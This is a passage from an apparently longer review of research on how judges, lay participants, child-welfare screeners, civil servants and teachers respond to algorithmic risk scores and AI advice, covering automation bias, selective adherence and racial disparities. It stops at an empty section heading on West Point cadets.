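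Professional risk also matters, and was why many judges and lawyers in the Canadian survey preferred to use risk tools. Other judges resist the tools, including those in Pruss's (2023) fieldwork on a tool for predicting reoffending. Albright cites this fieldwork and Christin's (2017), which both found a gap between how courts were supposed to use algorithms and how they did use them.

A judge can have good legal grounds for setting a score aside. Under Wisconsin law, the Dane County judges had to consider a defendant's ties to the community, which the Public Safety Assessment leaves out. A judge who releases a high-scoring defendant because the defendant has a steady job and a family nearby may be applying the statute correctly, although the record would show only that the judge departed from the recommendation.

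The reasons judges give are not always a reliable guide to what they do, particularly when the subject is blame. A judge who cites the law in open court may be protecting himself from criticism for a decision he would have made anyway. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges in their study about what mattered when setting money bail, so they could compare the judges' answers with their decisions. The accurate and inaccurate judges gave similar answers about the facts the tool already used, which agrees with the court records, but they differed about everything else. The less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford to pay.

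## Experiments on risk scores in mock bail and loan decisions

Court records show what a judge decided but not how risky the judge thought the defendant was, so they can't show whether a score changed the judge's estimate of risk or the importance the judge gave to it. Between 2018 and 2020, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran three online experiments in which they could ask people for their estimates directly. They recruited members of the American public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks.

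For the bail task, Green and Chen built a tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial, 29.8% of whom committed pretrial misconduct. The tool used a defendant's age, type of offence and criminal record to predict whether the defendant would commit misconduct. Given one defendant who did and one who did not, it ranked the first as riskier about two times in three, which is typical of the tools that courts use.

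### The same score for Black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked whether people respond differently to a risk score depending on the defendant's race. In June 2018, 554 participants each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles gave race and sex, which the tool that produced the scores did not use. A randomly chosen 304 of the participants also saw the tool's score for each defendant.

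Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers measured for each prediction as

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant committed misconduct and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens, while a prediction of 0% earns either 1 or nothing. Participants without the score averaged 0.756, those with it averaged 0.786, and the tool alone averaged 0.807. The score helped, but most people who saw it would have done better by copying it.

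The researchers measured the score's influence on the same scale as the weight of advice, but they compared the average predictions for the same defendant from people who saw the score and people who didn't. When the score was lower than the average prediction made without it, its influence was about the same for Black defendants (0.61) and white defendants (0.60). When the score was higher, it influenced predictions more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

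The difference in influence was about 26%, but its effect on the predictions was small. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That gap was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant, but it was when they counted every prediction separately.

Participants also predicted higher risk than the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and lower risk in 29% and 37%, respectively. Once the researchers accounted for age, offence and criminal record, race no longer predicted these departures from the score. Participants seem to have added risk for prior arrests and convictions that the tool had already counted, and which Black defendants had more of on average. After similar adjustments, however, race still predicted how much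 higher scores influenced participants. That result looks like selective adherence, though the experiment did not measure what participants believed about race.

### Six ways to present a prediction

In March 2019, Green and Chen tested whether a different presentation would help. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, they assigned 1,156 people to the bail task and 732 to a new task, predicting whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant made 40 predictions under one of six conditions.

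The table gives average accuracy on the same scale as before. The reliance column shows whether people gave more weight to the score when it turned out to be more accurate. The last column compares how much participants' predictions differed from the score for Black and for white defendants. It covers only bail because the loan data did not record race.

| Condition | Accuracy (bail; loans) | More reliance on better scores? (bail; loans) | Extra risk added for Black defendants |
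|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750; 0.757 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Score shown | 0.774; 0.802 | Less; no clear relation | 2.3 points |
| Score already filled in as the answer, which users could change | Better than no score, similar to score shown | No clear relation in either | Significant gap |
| Own answer first, then the score and a second answer | 0.782; 0.813 | No clear relation in either | 0.6 points, not significant |
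| Score with the factors that raised or lowered it | Better than no score, similar to score shown | Less; more | Significant gap |
| Score, then the true outcome after each prediction | 0.751; 0.779 | Less; no clear relation | 4.1 points |

The tool alone scored 0.803 for bail and 0.823 for loans, higher than participants averaged with any presentation of its advice. Participants came closest when they had to answer before seeing the tool's score, a form of cognitive forcing. Most of the benefit appeared in their first answers, before they saw the score for that case. In the bail task, first answers averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw scores, and second answers averaged only 0.010 higher than first answers. Green and Chen suggest that participants learned to predict better by comparing their own answers with the tool's.

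Telling people the true outcome had the opposite effect. A defendant either commits misconduct or doesn't, and after seeing the first result, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. In the bail task, the share of predictions that matched the tool's score fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% on the rest. Extreme answers reduce the average reward under this scoring rule. For a defendant whose risk really is 30%, a prediction of 30% earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.70 for a prediction of 0%.

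Participants were poor at telling when to rely on the tool. Only the explanations in the loan task led them to rely more on better predictions, and the same kind of explanation had the opposite effect in the bail task. But the test was hard, because the profiles contained only the facts that the tool had used and, for defendants, race and sex, which left participants little extra information for spotting its mistakes. A judge who has more information, for example from speaking to the defendant's employer, might do better.

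The racial difference from the first experiment appeared again. When participants saw only the score and it was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Answering first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07, but the researchers measured influence differently in that condition, using each participant's first answer as the starting point. The drop from 2.3 points to 0.6 in the last column of the table is a fairer comparison.

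### The estimate of risk and the weight given to it

Predicting risk is only part of a bail or loan decision. A judge must also consider the defendant's liberty, and a government lending programme may exist to help people banks turn away. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes how people balance risk against these other considerations. In May 2020 they gave 1,040 people the bail task and 1,100 a task about government loans for home improvements.

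The researchers asked about a quarter of participants only for risk estimates and the rest only for decisions. They did not ask anyone for both because asking about risk could itself make people think more about it, which would hide the effect of the score. Within each group, some participants saw the tool's score, a percentage with no recommendation, and others did not.

For each defendant or applicant, the average estimate from people who saw the score stood in for the risk perceived by decision-makers who saw it. The researchers did the same for people without the score. They then fitted the equation

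log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × R

where P is the probability that a participant detains the defendant or refuses the loan, and R is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points. A higher a means that participants are more inclined to detain or refuse at any level of risk, and a higher b means that their decisions depend more on risk. If the score changed only people's estimates, R would change but a and b would stay the same.

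In the bail task, the risk score lowered a from −2.74 to −3.88 and raised b from 0.60 to 0.87, so participants became more lenient at low risk and harsher at high risk. In the loan task, the score raised a from −4.15 to −3.41 without significantly changing b, so participants became more cautious at every level of risk.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
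|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

According to the fitted model, when the score lowers a loan applicant's perceived risk from 40% to 30%, the chance of refusal rises from 14.7% to 18.8%. If only the perceived risk changed, the chance of refusal would fall to 8.7%.

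Seeing a risk score could make decisions worse even when the score is accurate, if it also changes how people weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a true default risk of 30%, and the programme considers a default and the refusal of a good borrower equally bad, so officials should refuse only applicants whose risk is above 50%. An official who overestimates the risk at 40% still approves all 100 loans, and 30 borrowers default. She then sees the score and corrects her estimate to 30%, but seeing it also makes her treat a default as three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Her threshold for refusing falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so she refuses everyone, including the 70 applicants who would have repaid. The programme counts both errors equally, so she has made 70 errors instead of 30.

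The effect was milder in the loan task. Participants who did not see the score put the risk of default at 38.5% on average, but only 15.3% of the borrowers had defaulted. Seeing the score lowered the average estimate to 24.3%, but refusals did not fall, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, a statistically insignificant change. In a simulation with 4,231 other applicants, better estimates alone would have reduced refusals from 22.2% to 14.9%. Including the change in how participants weighed risk raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points, to 23.2%.

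In the bail task, the average estimate fell from 40.6% to 38.9%, and detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. In the simulation, the new weighting of risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points, from 5.6 to 7.5. It made decisions more lenient at low perceived risk and harsher at high perceived risk, so Black defendants, whose perceived risk was higher on average, gained less from the leniency and lost more from the harshness. The new weighting still reduced detention for both groups, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants. Whether someone welcomes that result can depend on whether they care more about the number of Black defendants in jail or about equal treatment.

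Participants did not seem to notice the change. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among the aims that an official should consider. In the loan task, those who had seen the score gave 39 points to the likelihood of repayment, and those who had not gave 41. No difference in either task was significant. When asked directly, people who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

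The conclusion assumes that the score influenced decision-makers' views of risk as much as it influenced the estimates made by other participants. That is uncertain, because only the estimators earned a bonus for accuracy. If decision-makers paid less attention to the score, they would still have thought the loan applicants fairly risky, and part of their apparent extra caution would reflect that belief. Green and Chen accept that the score may have influenced decision-makers less, but they argue that this could not explain why refusals became more common for nearly half the applicants whose estimated risk had fallen. Many of those cases could be due to chance. A better argument is that decisions did respond to the score to some extent, so refusals should have fallen at least a little if nothing else had changed. Some extra caution therefore seems likely, but 8.3 points may overstate it.

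The bail result has a different weakness. Without a score, people probably disagree more about how risky a defendant is, so the group's average estimate is a poorer guide to what any one decision-maker thinks. That alone would make decisions appear less closely tied to risk. A score could therefore raise b by bringing people's estimates closer together, without changing anyone's priorities. The researchers considered the related possibility that scores make people more confident in their estimates, but found no significant change in reported confidence.

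### From online participants to judges

The basic bail results were repeatable. The researchers had run a smaller trial in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020 to check that the pandemic had not changed people's behaviour. Detention rates for the same 100 defendants had a correlation of 0.97 between the two trials, and the relation between perceived risk and decisions did not differ notably. The same team ran both trials on the same website, however, so the similarity is weak evidence about other populations.

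Judges hear from lawyers and see the defendant, while these participants read seven facts and took about 19 minutes over the whole experiment. Nobody went to jail or lost a loan because of a participant's answer, so participants lacked the fear of blame that may affect real judges. Judges may also give a score less weight. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. In the Dane County trial, a printout of scores and recommendations barely changed judges' decisions. These differences and the trial result are reasons not to assume that the experimental effect sizes apply to courts.

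Green and Chen, however, point to studies in which judges showed many of the same biases as laypeople. In other studies, financial professionals became more cautious after researchers prompted them to think about risk, and experience did not prevent this. These studies make it plausible that a risk score could have a similar effect on professionals, but they did not test risk scores.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) tested this more directly in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asking 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant. Judges read about either a relatively poor or a relatively affluent defendant, and some also received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges more likely to imprison the poor defendant and less likely to imprison the affluent one. Judges can therefore respond differently to risk information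 depending on the defendant's wealth, as participants in the first experiment did depending on the defendant's race.

The judges' sentences do not show whether the assessment changed their priorities. Green and Chen point out that it may have made them care more about preventing crime or changed how dangerous they thought each defendant was. For example, a judge might see a risk assessment as confirming her suspicions about a poor defendant but doubt the same assessment of an affluent one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a second group of judges to estimate the same defendants' risk without sentencing them.

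## Child-welfare screeners and wrong or extreme risk scores

Child-welfare screeners work for county agencies in the United States that receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and they help decide which families to investigate. They have the caller's account of what happened and the family's records, so they know more about a case than the participants in Green and Chen's experiments, who knew almost nothing beyond the facts the tool had used. Wrongly dismissing a report may leave a child in danger, while wrongly pursuing one puts a family through an investigation that can be intrusive and traumatic.

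### From a hotline call to an investigation

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare screener questions the caller and searches the county's records for the people involved. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, including sexual abuse and bodily injury. For most others, the screener recommends investigating the family ("screening in") or closing the report ("screening out"). The screener then runs a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and passes the report to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

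*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the county introduced in August 2016. That version used two statistical models. One estimated how likely the county was to remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. Scores of 15 or more counted as high risk. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen displayed a "mandatory" flag. A supervisor could override the flag but had to give reasons.

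The models calculated the risk score from the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts, public benefits and mental health services, along with demographic data. The score is not an estimate of whether the allegation is true. Screeners saw neither the inputs nor an explanation of the result.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a fault that distorted the scores for more than a year after the launch. Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier cases might appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores from the county's records and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. The fault provided rare evidence of how screeners respond to wrong scores, because a trial that gave them false scores about real children would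 be unethical.

They left out reports with no score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, many of which named more than one child.

Workers responded to the tool by changing which cases they investigated. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory flag under the recalculated scores, up from 58% before. The overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had staff for only so many investigations.

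Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Workers also investigated cases that should have been flagged at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

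Workers were less consistent when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated cases scored too high much like correctly scored ones.

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After an investigation, the county decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, it did so for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

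De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, but the workers may not have noticed the errors. Suppose a family's displayed score is 12 but should be 18 because the county has removed a child from that home before. A screener who reads about the removal in the file would recommend an investigation even if she had never looked at the score.

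In a follow-up to their paper, under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the fault had not affected cases at random. They compared cases with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. If workers had corrected the errors perfectly, they would have investigated underestimated and correctly scored cases equally often. Instead, the odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high for the underestimated cases. Once investigated, these cases were also more likely to lead to services or to reopen an old case. The affected families were apparently riskier than even their recalculated scores implied, so the workers' high investigation rate reflects those families' circumstances as well as any correction of the score.

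The follow-up also found a hint of automation bias. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds of investigation by about 2.4, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, because only 41 reports carried a mistaken flag. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because workers may follow a mistaken flag less often than a correct one but still investigate more often than they would with no flag.

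### The information that workers had

Workers could compensate for the fault because they had the caller's account and could still see the correct history in the county's data system when the tool's query returned zero. Many had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether explanations would have helped. If the screen had listed "previous cases: 0", a worker might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the list and not opened the file.

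Newer workers may be more vulnerable to wrong scores. The 2022 paper *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. Closer agreement is not necessarily worse, and the senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at a given score. But as experienced staff leave, an agency may lose the people best able to work without the tool.

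### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, which the county has never allowed. They assumed that every score of 15 or more would lead to an investigation and applied this rule to the corrected scores in nearly 48,000 records from August 2016 to May 2018, each covering one child in one report. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison using the scores that workers saw, but assumed that the algorithm would select the same share of reports for investigation as the workers did.

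| Study | Decision-maker | Black children investigated | Comparison group investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Algorithm alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
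| Fogliato and colleagues | Algorithm alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |

The first study uses white children as the comparison group, and the second uses all reports without a Black child. The studies also selected cases differently, so their gaps are easier to compare than their rates.

The 20-point figure is near the top of the possible range, since only one cut-off from 10 to 20 would have produced a larger gap than 15 did. But workers had a smaller gap than the algorithm at every cut-off. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the main findings with updated data from the county.

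Workers' discretion therefore prevented a gap that full automation would have created. The actual gap with the tool was little or no smaller than before, so these figures are weak evidence that the tool made screening more equal.

A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily fairer, because their need for protection may differ. Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm was better than workers at predicting the outcomes it was designed to predict. They argue that workers had different goals, so accuracy on those outcomes is an incomplete test of the workers' decisions.

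The researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. The workers said they judged each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. A GroupLens (2022) blog post with the same title as the paper describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents more often had old convictions, ignoring those convictions would narrow the racial gap, even if the worker never thought about race.

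Workers may have partly reconstructed these accounts, because the researchers interviewed them at least three years after the decisions and showed them the racial figures before asking about those figures. The records suggest that workers weren't simply correcting for race, since they also investigated some Black children whom the algorithm would have screened out and screened out some white children whom it would have flagged for investigation. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the scores differently depending on race, and attributed the smaller gap to the other information they used.

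A tool can also reduce unequal treatment by workers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills, found that access to a score reduced over-investigation of low-risk Black children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare these children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### How caseworkers talk about a score

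In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers reviewed 207 reports. Unlike decision records, transcripts can show how caseworkers use a score in their discussions. As part of a larger trial, the county randomly chose which teams could see a new tool's scores.

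The tool estimated the risk that the county would remove a child from home within two years. It gave a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the percentage of children removed at each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. It calculated the score from past child-welfare and benefits records and used nothing from the current report.

Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report. They read the family's history, then the new allegation, and discussed what to do. Those with access to the score looked at it only after this discussion.

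Caseworkers paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as "useless". One team that could not decide about a family found that its score was 8 and still could not decide. In the transcripts, caseworkers talked only about the score and never discussed setting a percentage above which they would investigate.

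Very high and very low scores received more attention. When an extreme score agreed with the team's decision, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the decision.

When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they looked for faults in the tool. Some argued that it relied too heavily on the past. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns in its history were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others thought the tool exaggerated some risks, such as a parent's drinking, which they considered serious only if it endangered the child. Caseworkers also complained that the tool lacked context, such as whether the family was already seeing a social worker or whether the person making the report was in the middle of a bitter divorce.

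Some of this criticism was sound, because the tool did ignore the current report, but some was mistaken. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the parent's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. They habitually looked for faults only in unwelcome scores, which resembles selective adherence, although here the prior belief came from reading about the particular family.

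Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both from screening out to investigating. In one, a report of physical abuse lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the team to take seriously the possibility that abuse had caused the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. A score of 20 led them to alert the colleagues handling the open report and propose a joint investigation.

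The researchers also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts. By their estimate, the odds of investigation for a family scoring 20 could plausibly have been anywhere from about a seventh to three times those for a family scoring 1. Also, if caseworkers were judging the same risk as the tool, their decisions should have followed the scores to some extent even if they never looked at them. The lack of association may mean that the teams were instead judging how serious the new allegation was.

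Other evidence also suggests modest effects, but not always in the same direction. Eiermann and colleagues cite results from the larger Douglas County trial, where access to scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, with no matching change for low-risk ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another western county, where teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon because of a technical limitation. They report that access to scores reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no effect at higher risk, and had less influence over time. However, one passage in their working paper instead describes an increase for low-risk families. They also lacked exact records of which reports morning and afternoon teams had handled before the tool was introduced.

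### Protecting children, leaving families alone and avoiding blame

The transcripts in Eiermann and colleagues' study show several of the caseworkers' values, though the researchers did not set out to measure them. Concern for the child's safety is clearest in the two changed decisions. The caseworker who saw the score of 20 was no longer "comfortable" with the decision and wanted somebody to talk to the family, but did not claim to have learned anything new about them. That could reflect a higher estimate of the risk, or a stronger sense of how bad it would be to miss a case of sexual abuse.

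Some of the reasons caseworkers gave for dismissing high scores show a reluctance to intrude on families. In another case with a score of 19, a caseworker pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, even if only small pieces, and had eventually got home from school. The caseworker argued that the home fell short of a good one but did not justify an investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this conflict between protecting children and preserving families as a double bind for child-welfare agencies.

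The scores alone could not determine whether to investigate, because that also depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless investigation. If removal from home is a proxy for the harm an investigation should prevent, then at a score of 20, with a 35% chance of removal, an investigation is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 1.9 times as bad as a needless investigation (0.65/0.35). At a 5% chance, it has to be at least 19 times as bad. Because the teams never discussed the percentages, they did not have to say how they weighed the two errors.

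Fear of being overruled or blamed was less apparent. One team that had decided to screen out a family worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". As with bail, lenient mistakes are more visible, since a missed case can end in a child's death and public anger. But caseworkers usually kept to their original decision when the score suggested a different one. They may have been less open about blame than about other matters because they knew researchers were recording them.

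### Do these cases refute automation bias?

The Allegheny study is good evidence that people do not inevitably follow a machine. It does not rule out automation bias among screeners, because the fault mostly tested for omission errors. According to the counts in the follow-up paper, 1,958 reports were missing a flag they should have had, and only 41 carried one by mistake. Workers largely avoided omission errors, but signs of automation bias appeared in the few cases where they could follow a false alarm.

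Most of the errors were also small, and conditions were favourable. Access to correct information cannot fully explain the result, because the students in Skitka's flight experiments had it too. The order of work is a more likely explanation, because screeners had to gather the facts before they ran the tool, whereas the students could let the aid watch the gauges for them. In Douglas County, caseworkers also had to discuss each report with colleagues first. An agency that displayed the score at the start, or gave staff two minutes per report, might get a different result.

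The transcripts also do not show whether caseworkers were right to resist the scores. Eiermann and colleagues did not know which scores were misleading or what later happened to the families, so they could not tell sound overrides from algorithm aversion. The meetings also took place soon after the tool was introduced, when staff still regarded it as experimental.

In Allegheny County, researchers could compare the scores with final decisions but could not see what each worker had read or believed. They also lacked a true measure of danger. The recalculated score showed only what the tool should have displayed, and it could be wrong about a family even when every input was correct. The decision to offer services was also an imperfect measure, because the same agency made it and it was known only for families the agency had investigated. Researchers could test the score's influence more directly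 by recording each screener's recommendation before the score appears and comparing it with the final decision, separately for scores that later prove right and wrong.

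## Officials, graders and cadets: beliefs about the person judged and about the machine

The Douglas County caseworkers looked for faults mainly in scores that contradicted what they had concluded from a family's file. An official can also have expectations before she opens a file. She may expect less of someone from a particular ethnic group, and she may expect computers in general to be accurate or useless. Researchers can test the two expectations separately by changing either the person described in a case or the label on the advice.

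Suppose an official is deciding whether to end a teacher's contract. She starts with a probability p that the teacher performs poorly. An adviser then predicts poor performance, and she believes that this adviser judges any teacher correctly with probability r. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

new odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

where odds of 1 mean a probability of 0.50. The table shows her new probability for four combinations.

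| Initial probability of poor performance | Adviser believed right 60% of the time | Adviser believed right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

If she ends contracts only above 0.60, she follows the advice in one of the four cases. Now suppose she trusts the adviser at 80% but, because of a stereotype, starts at 0.40 for minority teachers and 0.20 for everyone else. She will then follow the advice about a minority teacher and reject the same advice about a non-minority teacher with the same record, which is selective adherence. This can happen even though she trusts the adviser equally in both cases.

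### Stereotypes in the Dutch public sector

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on a personnel decision. Participants read about teachers and saw a prediction of their performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers would count it as automation bias if people followed the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's, despite the same contrary evidence.

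Neither the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, nor the second, with 904, found automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from the algorithm and those from the expert.

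The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made them alert to discrimination. Shortly before the experiment, the scandal had revealed that Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying in part on an algorithm with discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible, but both the participants' occupation and the timing differed from the earlier test of selective adherence. Civil servants may be less prone to it at any time, or they may have been careful to look fair in a survey about the issue their employers were in trouble for. Of the two experiments that tested for selective adherence, only the one with members of the public found evidence of it.

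The finding of no automation bias also means only that advice had no more influence when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to an expert. Skitka's flight experiments compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. This study's comparison group had advice from an expert, so participants could have followed a lot of bad algorithmic advice without showing automation bias, as long as they followed the expert's just as much.

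Governments that adopt algorithms to make decisions more neutral may therefore not succeed, because officials may act on an algorithm's warnings more often for one group than for another, even if the algorithm treats both identically. Going back to human experts would not solve the problem, since participants followed the expert's advice just as selectively.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

Unlike the Dutch participants, Greek teachers were influenced by the label on the advice, but only when the advice was too severe. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI grading system had.

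The mark was always wrong. The exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed which ones the student had got right. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Each teacher saw one version and entered the mark the work deserved. Teachers needed no special expertise to find the error, because they could count the correct answers.

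The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline figure is 22%, the amount by which the AI label widened the gap in the harsh version after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject, county, age and usual leniency. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either way, the effect is real but modest, since teachers corrected roughly half of a harsh error whoever they were told had made it.

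In the lenient version, the label had no clear effect. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, so this result alone would be weak evidence of a difference between the versions. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Teachers corrected lenient errors less than harsh ones under either label. Some may have missed the lenient errors, but others may have knowingly left the mark too high out of kindness. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said they allowed for illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when marking. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year.

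### Why severity might look like competence

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to teachers' beliefs about the grader. After choosing a mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and said whether they understood its reasoning. In a statistical analysis of the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. In *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's 2026 account of the research, Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

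The explanation is less well supported than the main result. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the researchers analysed each belief separately and the beliefs overlap. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so someone who had left the 5 in place might have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. The researchers also report that teachers thought the AI less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to the AI because they thought it more able. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

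Teachers corrected less of a harsh grading error when they thought a machine had made it, even though on average they viewed AI grading negatively. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33.

The label had a statistically significant effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Its effect among their counterparts was small and not significant. Monash Business School presents the younger, better-educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. A significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ.

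### How experience with AI changes reliance

Most people's beliefs about a machine depend partly on how much they know about such machines. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. An AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer.

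Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one measure of background. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

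*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that only 25 of its 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people with little or moderate background in AI than about specialists.

### West Point cadets and the public

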